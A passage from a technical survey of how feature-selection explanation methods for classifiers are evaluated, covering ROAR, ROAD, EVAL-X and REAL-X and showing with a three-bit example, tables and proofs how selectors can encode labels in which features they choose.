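Hiding the displayed value's position hurts the encoder that shows a when the label is probably 1 and b when it is probably 0. A displayed 1 then indicates a label of 1 with a probability of only 0.7, and the score drops to −0.611. But this protection is weak for text, because a word can be recognized without its position. In the punctuation example of Hsia and colleagues, a classifier trained on the extracts can learn what a full stop or a comma stands for without knowing where either mark appeared.

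Jain and colleagues call their method faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the extract. This is true of the predictor, but the extractor may have used the whole review to choose the extract. High scores are therefore ambiguous. In the 2023 tests on Yelp reviews, a FRESH classifier trained on words chosen by the attribution method DeepLift scored 97.1, against 96.9 for a model with the full text. The chosen words may have been sufficient evidence, or the choice itself may have helped the classifier. Jain and colleagues' user study is more informative because people classified the extracts using their ordinary knowledge of language, not a code learned from thousands of examples.

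### Hiding the mask

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate what a retrained classifier learns from the pixels from what it learns from the mask. Let M be the mask and x′ the image after the evaluator has removed some pixels and filled the gaps. Writing I for mutual information, they show that

I(x′; y) = I(x′; y | M) + I(M; y) − I(M; y | x′).

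The left side determines the accuracy a retrained classifier can reach. On the right, the first term is the information in the pixels once the mask is known, which Rong and colleagues want to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask adds once the filled image is known. If the evaluator fills gaps with a reserved value, the filled image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information.

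This can give a good explainer a poor score. Rong and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A sensible explainer marks the object, and ROAR removes it, but the position of the hole still reveals the answer. The retrained classifier stays accurate, which lowers the explainer's score.

Rong and colleagues' replacement, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the gaps with noisy linear estimates of the missing pixels so that the mask is hard to recover. They found that this let them skip the retraining without significantly altering the results, which cut the computation by up to 99%.

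ROAD corrects for masks that reveal the label by themselves. In the three-bit example, the marginal encoder's mask depends only on c and does not reveal the label by itself. When the evaluator removes the selected features, filling the hidden bit with a fresh coin flip therefore changes nothing, and the encoder still gets the best score of −0.693.

The result changes if the evaluator keeps the selected features and fills in the others, an order Rong and colleagues also consider. The predictor then receives three bits with no indication of which are real. For the marginal encoder, a retrained predictor can be confident only when the first two bits agree, so the score falls from −0.325 to −0.509. The selector that also shows c stays at −0.325, because the real value of c indicates which bit to use. Hiding the mask thus separates the two, although the marginal encoder still scores higher than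 the selector that always shows a, at −0.611. The calculation is easy here because the bits are independent and a coin flip is a perfect substitute for any of them, but convincing substitutes for missing parts of a photograph are much harder to produce.

ROAD also remains sensitive to the shape of the mask. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that blurring the importance maps of several explainers with a Gaussian filter improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, even though blurring cannot add any information about the classifier. The scores probably improved because blurred maps remove solid blocks, which destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained classifier with 71% accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left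 it with 28%.

### Keeping features instead of removing them

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) identify another reason ROAR can misjudge explainers. Many attribution methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so it leaves these in place. Suppose 4s and 9s share a stroke that is stronger evidence for a 9. ROAR removes the stroke from the 9s, where its score is high, and leaves it in the 4s, where its score is negative. The stroke then appears only in 4s, so it identifies them better than before. The pattern of removal therefore reveals the label, even though the explainer was not designed to encode it.

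The distortion can be large. Cai and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels in MNIST images that Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, ranked highest, and the retrained classifier still reached 97.0% accuracy. Removing pixels at random lowered accuracy to 78.6%, so by ROAR's standard Integrated Gradients was worse than random selection. When they instead kept only the 10% of pixels with the highest scores, accuracy was 99.0%, far above the same random baseline.

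They therefore recommend keeping the top-ranked features or, if the evaluator removes features instead, ranking them by the absolute value of their scores. They also propose retraining only the classifier's final layer, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds. This also ties the result more closely to the model being explained.

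These changes fix the problem with negative scores, but keeping features and retraining on them gives the marginal encoder −0.325 in the three-bit example. Retraining only the final layer leaves less room to learn a code, though that layer can still use any information about the mask that the frozen layers pass to it. How much it could learn this way is an open question, because Cai and colleagues tested gradient-based attribution methods, not selectors trained to raise the evaluator's score.

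## EVAL-X: an evaluator trained on random feature subsets

A predictor trained on an explainer's selections learns whatever those selections reveal about the label, including any code in the choice of features. EVAL-X avoids this by training its predictor on random subsets, with a coin flip deciding whether to include each feature. The network can then predict the label from any subset of the features, and it has had no opportunity to learn a code because none of its training masks depended on the input.

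### How EVAL-X works

An evaluator could train a separate model for each subset of the features and use whichever one matches the explanation. EVAL-X replaces all of these models with a single network. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an input x and its label y from the training data.
2. Flip a fair coin for each feature, and keep the feature only if the coin lands heads.
3. Put the mask token in place of every dropped feature.
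4. Adjust the network so that it gives y a higher probability when it receives this masked input.

In symbols, training maximizes

E[ log q(y | m(x, r)) ]

where r is the mask produced by the coin flips and the other symbols are as in the objective for training explainers. Unlike that objective, this one has no selector and no penalty on the number of features.

Jethani and colleagues then freeze the network. To score an explainer, they run it on test inputs, mask each input according to the explainer's selection, and measure how well the frozen network predicts the labels. They can use log-likelihood, accuracy or any other measure of predictive performance. One network can score any number of explainers, whereas ROAR trains new classifiers for each one. The network is also trained on masked inputs throughout, which avoids the problem that such inputs are out of distribution for an ordinary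 classifier.

In the three-bit example, where the label usually copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, each position of a masked input can hold 0, 1 or the mask token. EVAL-X therefore has to learn a label probability for each of the 27 possible masked inputs. The input (1, ?, ?), in which only a is visible and equals 1, comes up once in 16 draws on average. The coin flips produce it equally often when c = 1 and when c = 0, so the label is 1 in 70% of these cases, and the network learns to output 0.7.

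The marginal encoder, which shows only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0, produces (1, ?, ?) only when c = 1. The label is then 1 with probability 0.9, but EVAL-X still answers 0.7. The encoder's average score is therefore

0.9 × log 0.7 + 0.1 × log 0.3 = −0.321 − 0.120 = −0.441 nats,

compared with −0.325 from a predictor that has learned how the encoder chooses its bits.

### Why the best network gives the true probabilities

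Jethani illustrates encoding with a selector that keeps one pixel on the left of a picture to signal a dog and one on the right to signal a cat. During EVAL-X's training, coin flips decide which pixels remain, so the mask's shape is unrelated to whether the picture shows a dog or a cat. The network can therefore improve its predictions only by using the contents of the visible pixels.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective is highest when the network gives the true label distribution for every subset of the features. The proof has three steps.

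First, consider the training cases in which the coin flips produced a particular mask r and the visible features had the values u. The coins are independent of the input and the label, so knowing the mask adds nothing to what the values reveal:

P(y | x_r = u, mask is r) = P(y | x_r = u).

This is the step that fails for a predictor trained on an explainer's own masks, because the explainer looked at the input before choosing.

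Second, the average log-likelihood of any prediction equals minus the entropy of the outcome, minus the KL divergence of the prediction from the true distribution. With D features, each of the 2^D masks has the same probability, so the objective equals

−(1/2^D) × Σ_r { H(y | x_r) + E[ KL( P(y | x_r) ‖ q(y | m(x, r)) ) ] }

where the sum runs over all masks and H(y | x_r) is the label's remaining entropy once the features in r are known.

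Third, training can change only the KL divergences, because the entropies depend only on the data. Each KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the prediction matches the true distribution. Every mask has positive weight in the sum, so a mismatch on any of them lowers the total. The mask token makes every masked input distinct, so a sufficiently flexible network can match all of the distributions at once. The maximum therefore requires q(y | m(x, r)) = P(y | x_r) for every mask and almost all values.

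This argument doesn't require fair coins. A coin that landed heads 10% of the time would give the same optimum, because every mask would still have a positive probability. The coin's bias affects only how often a real network is trained on small and large subsets.

For an explanation with mask v and values u, an ideal EVAL-X uses P(y | x_v = u), while an ideal predictor trained on the explainer's selections uses P(y | x_v = u, E_v = 1), which also conditions on the explainer having chosen v. The two distributions are equal by definition if the explainer does not encode. If it does, the second predictor has a higher log-likelihood by the average KL divergence between them. For the marginal encoder this is 0.116 nats, the difference between −0.325 and −0.441. A large gap between an explainer's score with its own predictor and its score with EVAL-X is a sign of encoding, provided that both networks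 predict nearly as well as the ideal ones.

### REAL-X and BASE-X

Jethani and colleagues also use random masks to train an explainer. REAL-X has a selector and a predictor, like L2X and INVASE, but its predictor learns only from coin-flip masks. The two training objectives are

- for the predictor: E[ log q(y | m(x, r)) ], with r from coin flips;
- for the selector: E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ × (number of features in s) ], with s from the selector.

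The selector outputs a probability for each feature and keeps the feature with that probability. Training adjusts the selector to raise the predictor's log-likelihood, but the predictor never adapts to the selector. A chance link between a pixel and a label therefore cannot grow as it does in joint training.

The two networks can train together, or the predictor can train first and stay frozen while the selector trains. Jethani and colleagues found that the two schedules perform similarly. They estimate the selector's gradients with REBAR, which reduces the noise in the estimates by using a smooth approximation to the discrete choices.

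The table shows the effect on the three-bit example with a penalty of λ = 0.05 per feature, assuming that each predictor has reached its optimum.

| Selector | Encodes? | Objective in joint training | Objective in REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | no | −0.425 | −0.425 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | yes | −0.375 | −0.491 |
| c if the label is probably 1, nothing otherwise | yes | −0.350 | −0.718 |

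REAL-X reverses the order of the selectors. The last selector does worst because neither c alone nor an empty explanation carries any information about the label, so the predictor always outputs 0.5. The reversal depends on the penalty for selecting features, however, and Puli and colleagues later found that REAL-X can itself encode the label when the number of features is tightly limited.

REAL-X differs from L2X and INVASE in its predictor, gradient estimates and penalty, so any of these could explain a better result. Jethani and colleagues therefore built BASE-X as a control. It uses REAL-X's optimization method and penalty but trains the predictor jointly with the selector, so a difference in results between REAL-X and BASE-X should come from the random masks.

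### Synthetic data with a known control-flow feature

The first test used the three synthetic datasets with a control-flow feature. Each dataset had 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples, with eleven features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The sign of the eleventh feature determined which of two formulas gave the label's probability, and each formula used its own set of two or four of the other features. For every explainer, Jethani and colleagues chose the feature limit or penalty that gave the highest accuracy with the explainer's own predictor.

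The table gives the range of results across the three datasets. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Explainer | How often it kept the control-flow feature | Share of relevant features it kept | Share of kept features that were irrelevant | AUROC with its own predictor | AUROC with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
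| REAL-X | 100% | 93.5–98.4% | 2.6–10.7% | 0.782–0.875 | 0.774–0.873 |
| L2X | 24.3–61.5% | 78.5–81.1% | 19.0–22.0% | 0.752–0.852 | 0.742–0.848 |
| INVASE | 37.6–47.2% | 80.4–86.3% | 1.1–3.1% | 0.803–0.886 | 0.740–0.868 |
| BASE-X | 24.5–35.0% | 75.6–84.7% | 1.1–1.6% | 0.799–0.886 | 0.762–0.867 |

REAL-X kept the control-flow feature for every input in all three datasets, while BASE-X kept it for at most about a third of inputs. Since the two share an optimizer and a penalty, this is good evidence that the random masks cause the difference. REAL-X also kept more irrelevant features than BASE-X, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to its predictor's harder task of predicting well from random selections.

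EVAL-X also changed the ranking of the explainers. On the first dataset, INVASE had the highest AUROC of the four with its own predictor (0.803) and the lowest with EVAL-X (0.740). Unlike INVASE's own predictor, EVAL-X can't infer the formula from the choice of features, so when the eleventh feature is missing it has to average over both formulas.

The size of the difference depends on the measure. On the same dataset, EVAL-X accuracy was 68.6% for REAL-X, 68.5% for BASE-X and 68.4% for L2X, although L2X had kept the control-flow feature for only 24.3% of inputs. Accuracy depends only on which label the network gives the higher probability, so it doesn't change when a loss of information makes a prediction less certain without reversing it. Log-likelihood, which the theory of EVAL-X is based on, does change in such cases.

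Jethani and colleagues point out that the joint objective favors encoding, so training several versions of a jointly trained explainer and keeping the one that EVAL-X scores highest would solve the problem only if training had gone badly.

### Handwritten digits

In the MNIST test, Jethani and colleagues gave each of the four explainers the strictest setting that kept accuracy within 5% of the full-image network's. This rule gave L2X its one-pixel cap. All four explainers then looked successful by their own predictors' accuracy, but not by EVAL-X's.

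| Explainer | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

By encoding the label in one pixel, L2X got the best accuracy by the usual measure but the worst under EVAL-X. REAL-X kept pixels along the whole digit or in regions that distinguish the digit from others.

The INVASE result is harder to interpret because INVASE selected nearly the same pixels for every digit. The 43-percentage-point fall must therefore have come either from the small remaining variations or from EVAL-X predicting poorly on a pattern of pixels unlike its random training masks. The published figures do not separate these causes.

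REAL-X's accuracy also fell, by 7 points. Its predictor never trained on the selector's choices, so it could not have learned a code from them. More likely, the selector had adapted to its own predictor's mistakes, some of which a second network trained the same way did not make. This kind of gap would not arise between ideal networks.

### Chest X-rays

In the third test, the task was to recognize cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in X-rays. Doctors diagnose it from the heart's outline and its width relative to the chest. Jethani and colleagues took 5,600 X-rays from a public collection of 112,120, including all 2,776 labeled with the condition. The rest were normal. They used 5,000 for training, 300 for choosing settings and 300 for testing. The explainers selected superpixels, which are blocks of neighboring pixels, instead of single pixels. The rule for choosing the penalty or limit was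 the same as for the digits.

| Explainer | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X | AUROC with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 75.0% | 70.3% | 0.777 |
| L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.581 |
| INVASE | 74.3% | 52.3% | 0.548 |
| BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% | 0.595 |

A network given the complete images reached 78.0% accuracy. When the four explainers are scored by their own predictors, their accuracies are within a percentage point of each other. Under EVAL-X, the three jointly trained explainers (L2X, INVASE and BASE-X) are close to the 50% expected from guessing, while REAL-X keeps most of its accuracy. With 300 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so these results can't rank the three against each other, but their gap from REAL-X is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

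Jethani and colleagues then asked two radiologists to judge the explanations for 50 randomly chosen test X-rays. Each radiologist saw the four selections for every image in random order and ranked them by whether they gave enough information to diagnose cardiomegaly, with ties allowed. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

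The ranking measures how plausible the selections look to experts, not whether they encode the label. Suppose a selector showed the left edge of the heart in patients with cardiomegaly and the right edge in everyone else. Either edge would look sensible to a radiologist examining a single X-ray, who could detect the code only by comparing selections across patients with known diagnoses. The radiologists' preference for REAL-X shows that its selections contain anatomy that doctors use, which EVAL-X accuracy cannot establish.

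### Use in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has used both the REAL-X explainer and the idea of training on random masks. Two papers use REAL-X as a baseline for new explainers, but neither bases its comparison on EVAL-X scores.

Ellinson and colleagues compared REAL-X with their own explainer, Hide&Seek, on the same three kinds of synthetic data. In 20 runs on each dataset, REAL-X kept the control-flow feature at a median rate of 100%, against about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. This independently confirms the main synthetic result of 2021. Even with correlations of up to 0.9 between every pair of features, REAL-X's average rate over the three datasets never fell below 96.7%.

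REAL-X did less well on a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, in which many features, such as bills from successive months, are closely related. Ellinson and colleagues generated the labels from formulas so that they knew which features were relevant, and used the customer's age as the control-flow feature. They scored each explainer by F1, which combines the share of relevant features it finds with the share of its selections that are relevant. On the three versions of the task that had a control-flow feature, REAL-X scored 62, 66 and 52 out of 100, and Hide&Seek scored 74, 81 and 71. Although INVASE tends to encode, it beat REAL-X on two of the three versions, with scores of 57, 74 and 62.

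Ellinson and colleagues suggest that the coin-flip masks partly explain REAL-X's weaker predictions. In their tests on synthetic data, its predictor worked best when the selector kept many features and quickly got worse as the penalty rose. Fair coins keep half of the features on average, so very small selections are rare in training, and they become rarer as the input grows. With eleven features, about one random mask in 186 keeps a single feature. With a 784-pixel digit image, about 95% of masks keep between 365 and 419 pixels, and a mask that keeps only one will in practice never occur. EVAL-X trains on the same masks, so the criticism applies to it too.

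Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) make a related complaint about images in *From Pixels to Perception*. They introduce P2P, an explainer that selects whole regions of a picture, and compare it with REAL-X and several other explainers on photographs, keeping the same share of pixels for each.

| Dataset | Share of pixels kept | Complete image | REAL-X | P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 95.79% | 90.44% | 94.45% |
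| COCO-10 | 40% | 89.36% | 83.98% | 89.53% |
| ImageNet-9 | 30% | 94.45% | 89.31% | 94.42% |
| ImageNet | 50% | 71.22% | 69.08% | 68.70% |

The last three columns give classification accuracy. Vandenhirtz and Vogt conclude that REAL-X has desirable theoretical properties but performs poorly on real-world data, probably because its classifier is trained on random masks and then frozen, so it cannot adapt to the structured masks the selector produces. Still, REAL-X was slightly ahead of P2P on ImageNet, the largest of the four datasets. On ImageNet-9, 56% of the pixels it selected lay on the labeled object, compared with 69% for P2P and 39% for random selection.

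These accuracies come from each explainer's own classifier, and P2P trains its classifier jointly with its selector. Its advantage could therefore reflect better selections, a classifier better adapted to its masks, or information encoded in the masks. Another of the paper's baselines shows that a classifier adapted to its masks can be accurate without encoding. Vandenhirtz and Vogt trained a classifier on an evenly spaced grid of pixels covering 20% of each CIFAR-10 image, and it reached 94.56% accuracy. The grid is chosen without regard to the image's content, so it cannot encode the label. Scoring P2P's selections with EVAL-X would test for encoding, but a low score would be ambiguous if EVAL-X struggled with large connected regions.

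Other researchers use networks trained on masked inputs to calculate Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to those already visible, over every order in which the features could appear. The calculation needs a prediction for every subset of features. A network like EVAL-X, often called a surrogate model, provides these predictions. Jethani and colleagues suggested this use in 2021, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) trains a surrogate on masked inputs.

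For the three-bit input (1, 0, 1), an ideal EVAL-X gives the label 1 a probability of 0.5 with nothing visible and 0.9 with everything visible. The Shapley values divide this rise of 0.4 into 0.3 for a, −0.1 for b and 0.2 for c. The control-flow bit c receives credit because it makes the value of a more informative. The bit b gets a negative value because b = 0 lowers the probability of a 1 when c is hidden.

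## What EVAL-X rules out and what a size limit lets through

Because EVAL-X never trains on an explainer's masks, it cannot learn a code. But the explainer still processes the whole input before selecting which features EVAL-X receives. Puli and colleagues proved that if EVAL-X's network has learned the true label probabilities perfectly, an explainer with the highest possible score does not encode. Short explanations often cannot reach that score, however, and the best-scoring short explanation may encode.

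### Why the best possible score rules out encoding

When an explainer shows the features in mask v, an ideal EVAL-X predicts the label with P(y | x_v). The explainer's score is the average log-likelihood of these predictions.

Consider a single input x. The explainer computes its mask from x alone, so the label still follows P(y | x) whichever mask it picks. Predicting with P(y | x_v) instead loses the KL divergence between the two distributions. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

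score = −H(y | x) − E[ KL( P(y | x) ‖ P(y | x_v) ) ]

where H(y | x) is the label's entropy given the full input. A KL divergence is never negative, so no explainer can score above −H(y | x). An explainer that shows every feature reaches this maximum, which is −0.325 nats in the three-bit example. The second term is the shortfall, the distance between an explainer's score and the maximum.

Now suppose that an explainer has no shortfall. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if practically all of them are zero, so P(y | x) = P(y | x_v) for practically every input. Take all the inputs that receive the mask v and share the values u. Each of them has the label distribution P(y | x_v = u), so the group as a whole has it too. But this group consists of exactly the inputs with x_v = u and E_v = 1. Therefore

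P(y | x_v = u, E_v = 1) = P(y | x_v = u)

which is the condition for not encoding. EVAL-X is thus a weak detector.

The proof also shows that an explainer with the maximum score leaves out nothing that would help predict the label. The converse of the theorem is false, because an explainer that always shows c does not encode but scores only −0.693.

### Two sources of a shortfall

An explainer can fall short of the maximum by leaving out information about the label or by encoding it. A rearrangement of the formula separates the two:

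shortfall = [ H(y | explanation) − H(y | x) ] + E[ KL( P(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ‖ P(y | x_v) ) ]

The bracket measures the information about the label that the explanation omits, even for someone who knows exactly how the explainer chooses its features. The KL term measures the information that the choice of features adds to their values. EVAL-X ignores this added information, and the KL term is zero exactly when the explainer does not encode.

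Neither part can be negative, so the KL term cannot exceed the shortfall. In the three-bit example, an explainer that scores −0.40 might encode, but its KL term is at most 0.075 nats. A score close to the maximum is therefore reassuring, even though the theorem covers only the maximum.

The table splits the shortfall for several selectors in the three-bit example.

| Selector | Encodes? | EVAL-X score | Omitted information | KL term |
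|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | no | −0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 (marginal) | yes | −0.441 | 0 | 0.116 |
| always a, or always b | no | −0.611 | 0.286 | 0 |
| a if the label is probably 1, b if it is probably 0 | yes | −0.611 | 0 | 0.286 |
| always c | no | −0.693 | 0.368 | 0 |
| c if the label is probably 1, nothing otherwise | yes | −0.693 | 0 | 0.368 |
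| b if c = 1, a if c = 0 | yes | −0.780 | 0.368 | 0.087 |

EVAL-X penalizes a nat of omitted information and a nat of encoded information equally. An explainer that encodes a little can therefore score higher than one that omits a lot but encodes nothing. The marginal encoder scores higher than all three explainers that each always show one fixed bit, so EVAL-X is not a strong detector. Puli and colleagues prove this by comparing the marginal encoder with the explainer that always shows c. Two other encoders in the table tie exactly with non-encoding explainers, so a user could not tell them apart by score alone.

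The marginal encoder scores well even though EVAL-X has not learned its code, because the encoder reveals whichever bit has a value that, on its own, points to the right answer.

### The best explanation with one bit

This misranking matters more because people can't always search for the explainer with the maximum score. A limit on the number of features often makes that score unattainable.

Suppose an explanation of the three-bit example may contain only one bit. EVAL-X's network is fixed, so the best choice for one input does not depend on the choices for other inputs. The table gives the average score of each choice when c = 1, which makes the label copy a.

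| Bit shown | Score if a = b | Score if a ≠ b |
|---|---|---|
| a | −0.441 | −0.441 |
| b | −0.441 | −1.119 |
| c | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Showing a is always at least as good as the alternatives, and so is showing b when c = 0. The marginal encoder makes one of these choices for every input, so its score of −0.441 is the highest any one-bit explainer can get, as Puli and colleagues prove.

It shares that score with other explainers, because either bit is as good a choice as the other when a and b are equal. But every explainer that reaches −0.441, the highest EVAL-X score possible with one bit, encodes. It has to show the bit that the label copies when a and b differ, and either bit agrees with the likelier label when they are equal. The label therefore equals the displayed bit with probability 0.9 among the inputs for which the explainer shows that bit, compared with 0.7 among all inputs where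 the bit has the same value.

The best non-encoding one-bit explainer scores −0.611, which it can reach by always showing a. If a non-encoding explanation shows a or b, the label matches the displayed bit with probability 0.7, so the average score is −0.611. If it shows c or nothing, the average is −0.693. No combination of these choices can beat −0.611.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove a related result for their stricter rule, under which the chance of a selection may depend only on the selected values. If each explanation contains exactly one feature and every combination of feature values can occur, the input cannot influence which feature a selector obeying this rule chooses. The selector can only pick the same feature every time or draw one at random. A constant explainer is therefore a fair comparison for the marginal encoder.

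A limit of two bits removes the conflict, because an explainer can show c and the bit it points to, which scores −0.325 without encoding. In general, the guarantee applies only when the limit allows everything that helps predict the label. A user who doesn't know how many features that takes can compare the explainer's score with the EVAL-X score for complete inputs. If the two are equal, the limit has done no harm. If they differ, the explainer may be omitting information, encoding it, or both.

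### REAL-X under a size limit

REAL-X trains its selector against the same kind of predictor as EVAL-X, so it has the same weakness. Jethani and colleagues argue that because this predictor never adapts to the selections, it cannot predict accurately from selections that omit control-flow features. The three-bit example is a counterexample, because the predictor's best guess from the marginal encoder's selections is right 90% of the time, as often as with complete inputs, even though it gives the displayed bit a probability of only 0.7.

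A high enough penalty per feature has the same effect as a strict limit. With an ideal predictor and a penalty of λ per feature, the main candidates have the following values under REAL-X's objective.

| Selector | Objective | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the bit it points to | −0.325 − 2λ | −0.425 | −0.625 | −0.925 |
| only the bit that c points to | −0.441 − λ | −0.491 | −0.591 | −0.741 |
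| nothing | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Showing c improves the log-likelihood by 0.116 nats, which outweighs the penalty only when λ is below 0.116. Between 0.116 and 0.252, the marginal encoder has the highest value. Above 0.252, the best choice is to show nothing. Raising the penalty to shorten explanations therefore changes the best explainer from a non-encoding one to an encoding one, and only then to one that shows nothing.

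Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X with a limit of one feature on two simulated datasets. The first was the three-bit example with two extra noise bits. In the second, c was still a coin flip, but the other four inputs were continuous, and the probability of the label rose smoothly with whichever of a and b was relevant. For each binary input, they compared the permitted subsets and kept the one with the highest average log-likelihood, rather than training a neural selector. They did the same for the continuous data after rounding the inputs to whole numbers.

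The resulting explanations matched the marginal encoder's on at least 80% of the inputs. Some mismatches are expected with binary data, because a and b score the same whenever they are equal. Since the search was nearly exhaustive, the encoding results from REAL-X's objective under the size limit, not from poor training.

This result is compatible with the earlier tests in which REAL-X kept the control-flow feature for every input. Jethani and colleagues chose the penalties in those tests for accuracy rather than brevity, and the chosen values, 0.05 or 0.1, were at or near the bottom of the range they tried. Ellinson and colleagues also found that REAL-X reliably kept this feature, and they list REAL-X among the methods that avoid information leakage. But their theoretical analysis assumes a penalty small enough that the intended solution includes every important feature, and a tight size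 limit violates that assumption.

Oosterhuis and colleagues found independent evidence that REAL-X can exploit its selections. They built a dataset of ten fair bits in which the label was the square of a sum of five products, each of two bits. Because there are only 1,024 possible inputs, they could use linear programming to approximate the lowest prediction error that a selector can reach at each explanation length without leakage. REAL-X, L2X and INVASE all had errors below this limit. Unrepresentative samples cannot explain this, because they gave every method the complete data. The limit also excludes selectors that reveal only hidden feature values, so the result alone does not prove encoding in the narrower sense. But as in the one-bit case, an explainer scored better than any leak-free selection of the same size.

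### The measured scores

In the simulations, Puli and colleagues estimated the EVAL-X scores from 5,000 samples. They estimated the label's probability given the visible features by averaging over 500 random replacements for the hidden ones, which works because the features are independent. The marginal encoder scored about −0.4, and an explainer that always showed feature a scored about −0.6, in line with the −0.441 and −0.611 calculated for the three-bit example.

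They also scored explanations of the composite photographs, in which a color determines whether the label is that of the upper or lower animal. The table compares their results with the scores a perfect network would give, assuming that cats and dogs are equally common and always recognizable.

| Selector | Encodes? | Score with a perfect network | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the color and the animal that it points to | no | 0 | −0.34 |
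| only the animal that the color points to (marginal) | yes | −0.288 | −0.41 |
| the patch that best supports the prediction from the whole image (prediction-based) | yes | −0.288 | −0.41 |
| always the lower animal | no | −0.562 | −0.61 |
| the upper or lower color patch, depending on the label (position-based) | yes | −0.693 | −0.69 |

The measured order agrees with the theory. The best explanation scores better than every encoder, as weak detection requires, but two encoders score well above the constant explainer. The trained network gave the best explanation a worse score than it should have, which narrowed that explanation's lead over the two encoders from 0.288 to 0.07 nats.

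The marginal and prediction-based encoders tie because they largely make the same choices. If only one of the two animals matches the label, it must be the one the color points to, and it also best supports the correct prediction. If both match, a perfect network gives both the same score.

When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to selecting one of the four patches, it reproduced the marginal encoder on the entire dataset. They averaged exactly over the four possible selections instead of sampling them, so sampling noise did not affect the selector's training.

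### Why accuracy and AUROC can miss encoding

Jethani and colleagues reported EVAL-X results as accuracy and AUROC, but the weak-detection theorem applies to log-likelihood. In the three-bit example, the marginal encoder reaches the maximum on both accuracy and AUROC.

| Selector | Encodes? | Log-likelihood | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the bit it points to | no | −0.325 | 90% | 0.90 |
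| only the bit that c points to | yes | −0.441 | 90% | 0.90 |
| always a | no | −0.611 | 70% | 0.70 |
| always c | no | −0.693 | 50% | 0.50 |

When c is hidden, EVAL-X averages the correct probability with 0.5, because its input doesn't show whether the displayed bit is relevant. A probability of 0.9 becomes 0.7, and 0.1 becomes 0.3. Every prediction moves halfway towards 0.5 without crossing it, so accuracy does not change. AUROC does not change either, because it depends only on the order of the predictions, which stays the same. An encoder can therefore reach the best possible value of either metric, so EVAL-X with accuracy or AUROC fails even weak detection.

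Log-likelihood does not have this problem because it reaches its maximum only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The proof of weak detection uses this property to show that a zero shortfall implies equal distributions. The theorem would also hold for the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is minimized only at the true probabilities.

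Puli and colleagues confirmed the problem on both simulated datasets. The marginal encoder, the prediction-based encoder and the one-feature REAL-X explainer all matched the accuracy and AUROC of the best explanation. In the dataset with continuous inputs, the true probabilities take many values, but hiding c still moves each one halfway towards 0.5 and preserves their order.

In the 2021 results, a large drop in accuracy under EVAL-X, such as L2X's drop to 11.4% on the digits, is still strong evidence that the explainer's selected values do not support its predictions. High accuracy is much weaker evidence that an explainer does not encode. For the digits and X-rays, Jethani and colleagues chose the shortest explanations that were accurate enough. Under these conditions, REAL-X might leave out control-flow features, and the omission might not show up in either reported metric.

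### A lower limit for non-encoding explainers

Although EVAL-X cannot rank encoding and non-encoding explainers reliably, a very low score can still prove that an explainer encodes. If an explainer does not encode, P(y | x_v) is the true label distribution given the explanation. Its EVAL-X score is therefore −H(y | explanation), the negative of the entropy that remains once the explanation is known. Information cannot increase entropy on average, so this remaining entropy is at most H(y), the label's entropy before anything is known. Hence, for every non-encoding explainer,

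score ≥ −H(y).

The score exceeds this floor by the mutual information between the label and the explanation. An explainer that always shows c provides no information about the label and scores exactly −0.693, the floor for two equally common labels. With ten equally common digits, the floor is −2.303. If 5% of patients have a disease, the floor is −0.199, because always predicting a 5% risk already scores fairly well.

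A score below the floor means that the displayed values have made EVAL-X's predictions worse on average, which cannot happen without encoding. For example, the last selector in the first table shows b when the label copies a, and a when the label copies b. EVAL-X treats the displayed bit as moderately informative, but the bit is unrelated to the label among the inputs where the explainer shows it. The score is −0.780, below the floor of −0.693, so the explainer must encode. With a trained network, errors in the predicted probabilities could also push the score below the floor.

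A score below the floor reveals encoding, but a score at or above it doesn't rule encoding out, and the test misses the most useful codes. An explainer that signals the label through irrelevant features, such as height and hair colour, gives EVAL-X no information about the label and scores exactly at the floor, as the position-based encoder of the photographs did at −0.69. The marginal encoder scores −0.441, well above the floor, because the bits it shows usually point to the right answer. To turn the floor into a strong detector, an evaluator would have to score all such encoders below it without changing the scores of non-encoding explainers.

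## STRIPE-X: adding a penalty for information carried by the selection

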